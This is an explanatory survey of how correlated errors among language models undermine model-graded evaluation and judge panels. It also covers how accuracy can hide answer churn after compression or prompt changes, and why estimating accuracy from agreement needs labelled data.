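Shared errors affect evaluations in which one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models seemed more accurate than they were, because mistakes they shared with that model were marked as right. Goel and colleagues saw a similar bias in models that graded free-text answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher grades even after controlling for accuracy.

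### False agreement

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study the simplest case of one model checking another, in which both judge whether the same claim is true. False agreement (FA) is the share of false claims that both accept. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The covariance of the errors is FA − p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

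FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the effect of correlation. Whatever the correlation, false agreement must lie between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The rate at which both models are wrong can't exceed the lower of their two error rates, and it must be above zero if those rates add up to more than 100%. The table applies these limits to error rates of 10% and 5%. For the last column, we assume that half of all claims are false and that both models accept every true one.

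| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement | False claims among those both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 2.4% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% | 4.8% |

Of the claims the better model accepts on its own, 4.8% are false. Agreement from the second model reduces this share almost tenfold if the models' errors are independent, by half if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and not at all if the correlation is at its maximum. Each model's accuracy is the same in every row, so a user can't infer from accuracy alone how much agreement reduces the share of false claims.

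Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for 15 open models from five families on five datasets. It was 30.2% for the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, largely because the models answered yes too often. Adjusting those answers to accept only as many claims as probes on the models' activations did lowered it to 13.3%, while the probes themselves reached 9.1%. The probes' remaining advantage came almost entirely from higher accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the ordinary answers.

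#### Pairing different model families

Developers often choose a checking model from a different family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a fitted classifier.

| Probe | Correlation of errors, same family and different | False agreement, same family and different |
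|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36, 0.26 | 9.8%, 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42, 0.35 | 8.4%, 8.9% |

With both probes, the correlation was lower between models from different families, but false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. The formula shows that a small difference in accuracy can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the second model instead accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement returns to 9.8%. False agreement for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than checking who made the models.

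#### A lower bound that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without labels, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

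Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so without labels these 4 pairs look the same as pairs where both models agree on the truth.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, after correcting for their tendency to say yes. The floor showed that at least 2% to 11% was false. A model that answers consistently can have a floor near zero and still make many errors, so a low floor isn't reassuring. The method also requires at least one claim in each pair to be false, because it would wrongly count two true claims as a shared error. Without labels, there is no useful upper limit on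 shared errors, because every claim that both models accept could be false. Some methods estimate accuracy from agreement by making further assumptions about the errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find which of the jointly accepted claims were false. A classifier trained on both models' activations had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on only the better model's activations did slightly better. Ranking the claims with the stronger logistic probes, which were trained only to recognize true claims, gave an AUROC of 0.90. A more accurate probe therefore helped more in finding shared errors than adding a second model's activations.

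### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items and counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

Kohli expresses the panel's independence as an effective number of votes. Suppose each vote has variance σ² and every pair of judges has error correlation φ. The variance of the average of k votes is

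(σ²/k) · [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of φ = 0.391, so the panel provided n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges provide about 1.95. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same error patterns was right on about 94%. On three other datasets, including one that asked which of two chatbot responses is better, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

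The panel was wrong on 9.1% of items when its verdict was unanimous and on 36.9% when any judge disagreed. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but unanimous verdicts were still wrong far more often than the roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Many of these items are ambiguous, which probably exaggerates the shared errors. Kohli deliberately included items that annotators disagreed on, and several judges may have chosen the same reasonable minority reading. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem either, since the most highly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

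### Questions that every model gets wrong

The effective number of votes depends only on pairs of models, but a panel's best possible accuracy depends on all the models together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines β as the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that always returns one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, can't have an accuracy above 1 − β.

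Chen shows that β can't be determined from correlations between pairs of models. The table illustrates this with three models that each answer half of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. In every row, any two of the models are both wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions, as independent models would be, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Within each row, all the permitted combinations of right and wrong answers are equally common.

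| Number of models wrong on a question | All wrong (β) | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 3 (independent) | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Always 0 or 2 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Always 1 or 3 | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The second row has the highest limit but the worst vote because a right answer is always available, but wrong answers usually outvote it. A low β therefore shows that improvement is possible but doesn't guarantee that voting will achieve it.

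Chen tested 67 language models on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2%, about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. Any method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have scored at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's 83.6%.

Multiple-choice tests can make a panel's potential look much greater than it is. On multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right on every question, so the limit on the panel's accuracy was 100%. But if all 52 had guessed at random among four options, the chance that none would be right on a given question is only about one in three million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free-text answers, there were 10 that no model got right.

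Reaching the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tested four automatic methods of choosing one of 15 models using only the question. The best method captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could easily be chance. The method that used a language model to choose always picked the model with the best overall score.

### When a panel still helps

A panel is most likely to help when its members are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible three-model panels from 15 models and found that, on average, a vote was less accurate than the panel's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones. Weaker models often outvoted the strongest. Among six models with similar accuracy, however, votes among three different models beat votes among three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors were less correlated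 across the different models (0.42) than across the repeated samples (0.80). On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

Panels can also help when nobody knows which model is best. The best judge in Kohli's main test matched the panel, but finding that judge required an answer key. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. A developer who can grade a few hundred questions from the intended task may do better by finding the best model and using it alone.

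Choosing models that produce text in different ways may also reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou estimated this kind of difference by compressing pairs of responses with ordinary file-compression software. If C(x) is the compressed size of response x and C(xy) is the size of both responses compressed together, their distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance between two responses is low when they share patterns that the compression software can exploit. For example, responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 820 together have a distance of (820 − 400)/500 = 0.84. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same responses with their characters scrambled, which leaves differences in order and structure.

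They measured 38 models this way on open-ended chat prompts, and compared the results with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, though the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Differences in the meaning of the responses didn't predict fewer shared errors once this distance was taken into account. Under majority voting, five-model panels chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no answer key, so developers can use it to shortlist models before they have graded questions.

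## How can two runs have the same score but different right answers?

Developers often compare a model with a slightly changed version of itself, for example after compressing it or editing its prompt. They usually check that accuracy hasn't fallen. But accuracy can stay the same while many individual results change, because questions the model newly gets right cancel out questions it newly gets wrong. A two-by-two table shows both kinds of change. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions before and after a change:

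| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 62 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 22 |

Eight right answers turned wrong (breakages) and eight wrong answers turned right (repairs). If b is the number of breakages, c the number of repairs and N the number of questions, then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

churn = (b + c) / N

Both runs have 70% accuracy, but churn, the share of questions that are right in one run and wrong in the other, is 16%. Two runs that each get 70 of 100 questions right must have at least 40 of those questions in common, so churn could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. The change in accuracy matters most to someone choosing the better version, while churn matters most to someone who relies on particular answers that used to be right.

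### McNemar's test

The standard statistical test for this table is McNemar's, published in 1947. It ignores the questions whose result stayed the same and asks whether breakages and repairs are too unequal to be due to chance. If the change has no effect on accuracy, each changed result is equally likely to be a breakage or a repair. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 13 breakages and 3 repairs, the statistic is 100/16 = 6.25, which is good evidence that accuracy fell. With 8 of each it is 0, and it would still be 0 with 30 of each. The test looks only for a difference in accuracy, so it can't detect churn that cancels out.

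Churn alone doesn't show that a model got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that store some of their numbers with less precision. Out of about 25,000 questions, 8.7% switched between right and wrong in one version and 9.0% in the other. Accuracy barely changed in the first version but fell by 0.79 percentage points in the second, where about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 went from wrong to right. Chance would produce a gap that large less than twice in 100,000 tries.

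A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is unchanged, since a small test can miss a real fall. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin m chosen in advance. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = (2.49 / m)² × churn

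questions. With 16% churn and a margin of two percentage points, that is roughly 2,500 questions, far more than the 100 in the example. Passing would still show only that the two accuracies are close, not that the same questions are right.

### Churn between identical runs

Some churn occurs even when nothing has changed. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly is p, the probability that exactly one of two independent samples is correct is 2p(1 − p). For the four questions in the running example, this is 0, 0.48, 0.18 and 0.42. The expected churn between two runs with one sample per question is the average of these, 27%, although both runs have an expected accuracy of 50%.

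Setting the temperature to zero removes the random sampling, but some answers can still change between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware and how the software groups requests. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice at temperature zero with the same command, 1.3% of results changed. Hardware or software changes that should in theory have no effect altered 2.4% to 2.8% of results.

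### Compressed models with unchanged scores

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often through quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. In an August 2026 audit, Singh collected published per-question results for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters and used them to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. Median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy, up or down, was only 2.2 percentage points.

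In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Median churn among these was 7.2%, and only 17 had no churn. The most extreme was a 198-question test on one academic subject, with 34 breakages and 34 repairs. About a third of the results had changed, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.

Such ties are less surprising than they look, because many of the tests were small. If 68 results change and each is equally likely to go either way, breakages and repairs will be equal about 10% of the time. The extreme case also involved a model from 2023. Median churn was 13.7% for older models, mostly compressed by volunteers, and 4.8% for newer ones released by a single company. These figures include any churn that would occur between identical runs. If the 1.3% to 2.8% that Kübler and colleagues measured is typical, such churn is a small part of the total for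 the older models but could be a large part for the newer ones.

Comparing two compressed versions can be even less informative. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Singh did this five times, each with a different sample of the text that the methods use to adjust the compressed model. Average accuracy was 74.3% for GPTQ and 73.7% for AWQ, but 17.7% of results differed between them. Which method scored higher depended on the text sample, both here and in four of the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, so a developer who compressed the model once with each method could easily have picked the worse method.

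### Irrelevant text before the question

Models in everyday use often receive long inputs that have little to do with the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested an extreme version of this in July 2026 by placing about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. If Δ_i is the change in the share of right answers to question i, their two measures are:

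- Instability is the average size of the change, (1/N) · Σ_i |Δ_i|, whether the text helped or hurt.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls.

Suppose the added text changes the chance of a right answer from 1.0 to 0.8 on Q1, from 0.6 to 0.9 on Q2 and from 0.3 to 0.2 on Q4, and leaves Q3 at 0.1. Average accuracy stays at 0.5, but instability is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.15. With only four questions, the worst tail would contain only Q1, where the chance falls by 0.2.

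The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures. The last two columns already exclude an estimate of sampling noise.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
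| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's accuracy hardly changed, but its chance of a right answer on the worst tenth of questions fell by about 21 points on average. On GPQA, Mistral's accuracy fell by 3.0 points, while its worst-tail degradation was 53.2. Gemini on GPQA had the highest instability in the study, 13.6, but this was easier to notice because its accuracy also rose by 8.5 points.

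The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. When two models' most harmed tenths of questions were combined, only 9% of the questions were in both tenths, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A developer therefore can't use one model's failures to predict which questions the text will disrupt in another.

When text was added, GPT-5.4's results changed more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text. This uncertainty did not predict whether the text would help or hurt. Ratings of how ambiguous each question was predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

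Kübler and colleagues found a similar pattern with compression. They ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a low temperature and removed the questions whose result never varied, almost half of the total. The remaining questions included 86% of the results that changed under one kind of compression and 89% of those that changed under another. Repeated sampling can therefore help find the questions whose results are most likely to change.

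Most of the models in the irrelevant-text study answered without reasoning, which probably makes them look less stable than they are in normal use. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions and answers also changed GPT-5.4's results, so the effect isn't limited to invented words.

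### Separating real changes from sampling noise

With 20 samples per condition, a question's observed share of right answers can change even when its true chance of a right answer has not. If that chance is 0.5 in both conditions, the two observed shares will still differ by about 0.13 on average. Instability adds up the absolute differences, so they can't cancel out. Worst-tail degradation has a further bias, because the questions with the largest observed falls include some whose shares fell only by chance.

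Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimate this noise floor from the answers given without the added text. They draw simulated "before" and "after" samples from those same answers, so any difference is due to chance, and calculate both measures. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the averages from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, observed instability was 4.6 and its floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. Observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 and its floor was 10.6, so about half of each observed value was noise.

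The subtraction is only approximate, because the effects of noise and real changes aren't additive. If the chance of a right answer really falls by 0.5, noise is about as likely to make the observed fall smaller as larger, so it adds almost nothing to the average. Subtracting the full floor can therefore remove part of the real effect.

Splitting the samples, as in the held-out version of Sem-ECE, avoids this problem for the worst tail. The questions with the largest falls are identified using one half of the samples, and those falls are measured using the other half. Worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro measured this way was 12.0 for GPT-5.5, 29.0 for GPT-5.4 and 51.8 for Mistral, slightly more than the subtraction gave.

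Splitting the samples also tests whether a pattern is repeatable. On MMLU-Pro, the changes estimated from two halves of the same model's samples had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise can't explain why different models' changes were uncorrelated. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66 when the same samples were used to estimate both, but only 0.21 when separate samples were used. Using the same samples exaggerates the link because noise is largest on the questions where the model is most uncertain.

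### Larger document collections, paraphrases and revised prompts

Many systems look up documents before answering, so their answers can change when the document collection grows, even if the model stays the same. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, gave such a system 400 questions, first with one of the seven parts of a large web collection and then with all seven. They sampled two answers per question in each setup and used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers had the same meaning.

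Answers from before and after the expansion disagreed 21.1% of the time. Two answers from the same collection disagreed 10.9% of the time, so disagreement was 10.25 points higher across the expansion. Unlike churn as defined above, this figure counts any change of meaning, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

Accuracy, measured by exact match with a reference answer, fell by only 1.5 points. Among 800 paired answers, 46 went from matching to not matching, and 34 went the other way. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Some non-matching answers may have been right, since a longer answer that contains the reference doesn't count as an exact match.

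The excess can be much smaller than the share of questions whose most common answer changed. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the expansion reverses these shares. An answer from before the expansion and one from after it disagree 52% of the time, while two answers from the same collection disagree 48% of the time, so the excess is only 4 points. Ning and Li therefore also counted the questions on which the two earlier answers matched each other, the two later answers matched each other, and the earlier and later answers differed. They found 40 out of 400. On a second set of 200 questions, from TriviaQA, the excess was 2.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points.

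Rewording a question can also change the result. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models without random sampling. They compared each question's result under the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, both methods gave the same accuracy, but the results differed on 23.1% of questions. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, accuracy differed by 0.1 points, and the results differed on 13.9% of questions. On both tests, some of these differences are between a wrong answer and a refusal, so the share of questions that switched between right and wrong is lower. Rounding may also explain a few of the differences, as it did in the repeated runs at temperature zero.

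Models often answered at least one wording correctly after failing on the original, and Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign of knowledge that the model can't reliably retrieve. That may be true in many cases, but a model that is guessing is also more likely to be right at least once if it gets more attempts. A model with an independent 20% chance on each of five wordings would get at least one right 67% of the time.

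The overall score can also hide breakages when a prompt is revised. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models to improve their scores. On a legal test of 49 questions, the new prompt for GPT-4o mini repaired 8 results and broke 9, so 17 results changed but the score fell by only one question. In five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of changed results, or churn, was at least five times the net change. In another combination, the new prompt repaired 10 results and broke none, so high churn can also be entirely beneficial.

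These test sets were small, and each combination had only one optimization run. To check for noise, Mitra and Mahmud ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 questions from another benchmark, and only one result changed. A revised prompt changed ten results on the same benchmark, so noise probably explains only a small part of the changes there. Accuracy also rose by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose the prompt, but by only 5.2 on new ones.

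### What published results should include

Anyone can fill in the two-by-two table if developers publish the result for each question before and after a change, but they rarely do. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with per-question outputs for the tasks in the claim, though three sources released them for other tasks. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh concludes that outsiders can't check the claims properly, not that the claims are false.

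Singh recommends that developers choose a margin, run an equivalence test, report churn next to the change in accuracy, state how many questions the test needed, and release the per-question outputs. For a few thousand questions, those outputs take up only a few megabytes.

That list should also include repeated runs of each version, because a single run of each can't separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation. At least two runs per version are needed to estimate the noise, and more to measure changes on individual questions. The runs should use the same settings, and the published results should include the full outputs and grading rules as well as the marks. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the same model text raised measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

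## Can accuracy be estimated from agreement without an answer key?

A developer who uses a model on new questions usually has no answer key. Measuring agreement doesn't require one, so researchers have looked for ways to infer accuracy from agreement. Their methods rely on assumptions that language models often violate, and checking those assumptions requires answers that people have marked right or wrong. Even a few hundred marked answers can give a more trustworthy estimate of accuracy than agreement alone.

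### When disagreement equals error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random choices, such as their starting weights, and counted how often each pair disagreed on new images. Two classifiers that are each wrong on a third of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to two thirds of them, but the measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pairs with different starting weights had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the training images differed too, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

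Jiang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about an ensemble, the average of many such classifiers. If 70 of 100 classifiers call an image a cat, the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The ensemble is calibrated class by class if 70% of the images to which it gives a 0.7 probability of "cat" are cats, and the same holds for every other class and probability. They prove that when an ensemble is calibrated in this way, the expected disagreement between two of its classifiers equals their expected error.

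The proof is short. Let p_k be the probability of option k on one question, and let y be the true answer. Two independent picks are both k with probability p_k², so

expected error = 1 − p_y

expected disagreement = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

Every option that has probability q, on any question, contributes q² to the sum of squares. It contributes q to p_y if it is the true answer and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that a fraction q of these options are true answers, so their average contribution to p_y is also q × q = q². The two totals match for every q, so average error equals average disagreement.

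Suppose a calibrated model splits its answers 60/40 on each of ten questions. The more common answer is right on six of them and the less common one on the other four. Two sampled answers to the same question disagree with probability 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. A single sampled answer is wrong with probability 0.4 on six questions and 0.6 on four, which also averages 0.48. The disagreement rate therefore equals the average error rate, but it can't show which answers are wrong, because the split is the same on all ten questions.

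A low ECE is not enough for the theorem to hold, because ECE measures calibration only for the most common answer. Suppose the less common answer were never right, and a third option with probability 0 were right on those four questions instead. Confidence in the most common answer would still match its accuracy, but expected error would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, while disagreement would stay at 0.48.

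### Two samples from one language model

Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any classifier that gives probabilities, including two answers drawn from a single calibrated network. The same algebra applies to two samples from a language model. But their experiments covered only image classifiers, so expecting disagreement to match error in language models is an analogy, and it fails if the model is overconfident. The four-question example shows how:

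| Question | Disagreement between two samples | Error of one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Q3 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Q4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Someone without the answer key would estimate an error rate of 33% when the true rate is 50%. Q3 causes the gap because the model repeats a wrong answer, so its answers rarely differ.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap can't exceed a version of calibration error that covers every option. This limit can be too loose to help. In the example it is 0.85, while the actual gap is 0.17.

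The GPQA results in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* show that the gap can be large in practice. GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 0.89, so two of its samples disagreed at most about 21% of the time. But its majority answer was right on only 48% of the questions. Single samples must therefore have been wrong at least 41% of the time, even if every sample outside a wrong majority was right.

### Checking calibration takes labels

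Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, derive the theorem more simply and question its practical value. They point out that expected disagreement is the error rate a model would have if its probabilities were correct, so the theorem means that a calibrated model's error rate equals the one its probabilities imply. Checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, and anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

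Calibration measured on old data may not hold on new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration error rose as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even among new images of the same kind as the training data. The error was higher overall on a set that also contained images from another source. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a developer would most want to know the error rate.

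However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off in these tests, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues observed may therefore hold more widely than their explanation for it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) also finds that agreement can track accuracy without calibration. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on one set of unfamiliar images and 0.979 on another, although calibration was much worse on the second.

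When agreement and accuracy have a high rank correlation, agreement can help order models or datasets by accuracy, but it doesn't give their error rates. Even the order can be wrong for language models, since GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did but was no more accurate.

Another option is to improve the calibration first. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence on unlabelled questions to adjust a post-trained model's confidence, and reports results comparable to those of temperature scaling with labels. The method relies on the base model being calibrated on those questions, and checking that also requires labels.

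### Inferring error rates from several raters

An older approach compares several raters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true entries.

A simplified version with three models shows why this is possible. Suppose the models judge whether claims are true, and model i is right with probability p_i, whether the claim is true or false. If their errors are independent, models i and j agree with probability a_ij = p_i·p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j). Writing b_i for 2p_i − 1, this becomes

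2a_ij − 1 = b_i · b_j

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and solving them for the first model gives

b₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 and model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives accuracies of 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. The negative root, −0.8, fits the data equally well and would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%, so we also have to assume that the models are better than chance.

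Dawid and Skene's full model allows any number of classes and gives each rater a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each label for each true class. Let π_k be the share of items in class k, and C_j(k, l) the probability that rater j gives label l to an item of class k. After starting with rough estimates of both, the method repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. For each item, calculate the probability of each true class, which is proportional to π_k multiplied by C_j(k, l_j) for every rater j, where l_j is the label that rater gave.
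2. Use these probabilities as partial labels to recalculate the class shares and confusion matrices.

Researchers now use agreement to estimate the accuracy of language model output without an answer key. *ExeCRE* (2026), for example, treats several model-written programs as raters and estimates how often each is wrong.

#### What happens when raters share errors

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes that, once the true class is known, one rater's mistake gives no information about another's. This assumption is false for language models because they share many errors. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the average Kohli measured among nine judges. Each pair agrees on 74.8% of claims, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. The simplified formula would then give an estimated accuracy of 85% for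 each model.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if the independence assumption is dropped and a panel's errors can depend on each other in any way, its votes are compatible with any share of true claims from 0 to 100%. The votes could have the same distribution for true and false claims, and would then carry no information about the truth. Assuming that true claims get at least as many "true" votes as false ones doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be equal. The consistency floor, the label-free lower bound on shared error, avoids this problem because it also uses the fact that at least one claim in each pair is false.

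In tests with language models, the Dawid–Skene method has given modest results. Kohli found that it and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the answer key. *FUSE* (2026), which also combines models' verdicts without labels, reports better results than Dawid–Skene. *AGORA* (2026) notes that quality may vary continuously instead of falling into separate classes, in which case the Dawid–Skene model is wrong and more data can't remove all of the resulting error.

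#### Adding labels to the panel

With only two raters, agreement alone can't determine their error rates, even if their errors are independent. For yes-or-no labels, the data provide three independent frequencies, but the statistical model has five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments, and used 400 human labels as the starting point for its Dawid–Skene estimates. Its results therefore depend partly on those labels and on an added assumption that the language models are usually right.

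Labels can also make weak judges useful. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined judges' votes on which of two responses was better, and used half of the labelled pairs to turn the votes into calibrated probabilities. On one benchmark, using all 174 judges gave a log score of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges (lower is better). A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%, because its votes can be reversed once its accuracy is known. Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes gave better results.

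### Auditing answers by confidence group

A more direct approach is to have people mark a random sample of the model's answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make this more efficient by dividing the answers into confidence groups, or strata, and sampling at random within each. If π_j is group j's share of all the answers and a_j is the accuracy in its sample, then

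estimated accuracy = Σ_j π_j · a_j

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and people can check 100 of the answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Checked | Right among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 800 | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| 0.8 or below | 200 | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Each group's accuracy must be weighted by the group's share of all answers, which gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. If people checked 50 answers from each group and found the same accuracies, 65 of the 100 checked answers would be right, but the correct estimate for all answers would still be 80%.

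The confidences don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to sort the answers. The estimate would be just as valid if every answer in the upper group had a stated confidence of 99%.

The gain in precision depends on how much accuracy differs between the groups. With n labels divided in proportion to group size, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[a(1 − a) − Σ_j π_j (a_j − a)²] / n

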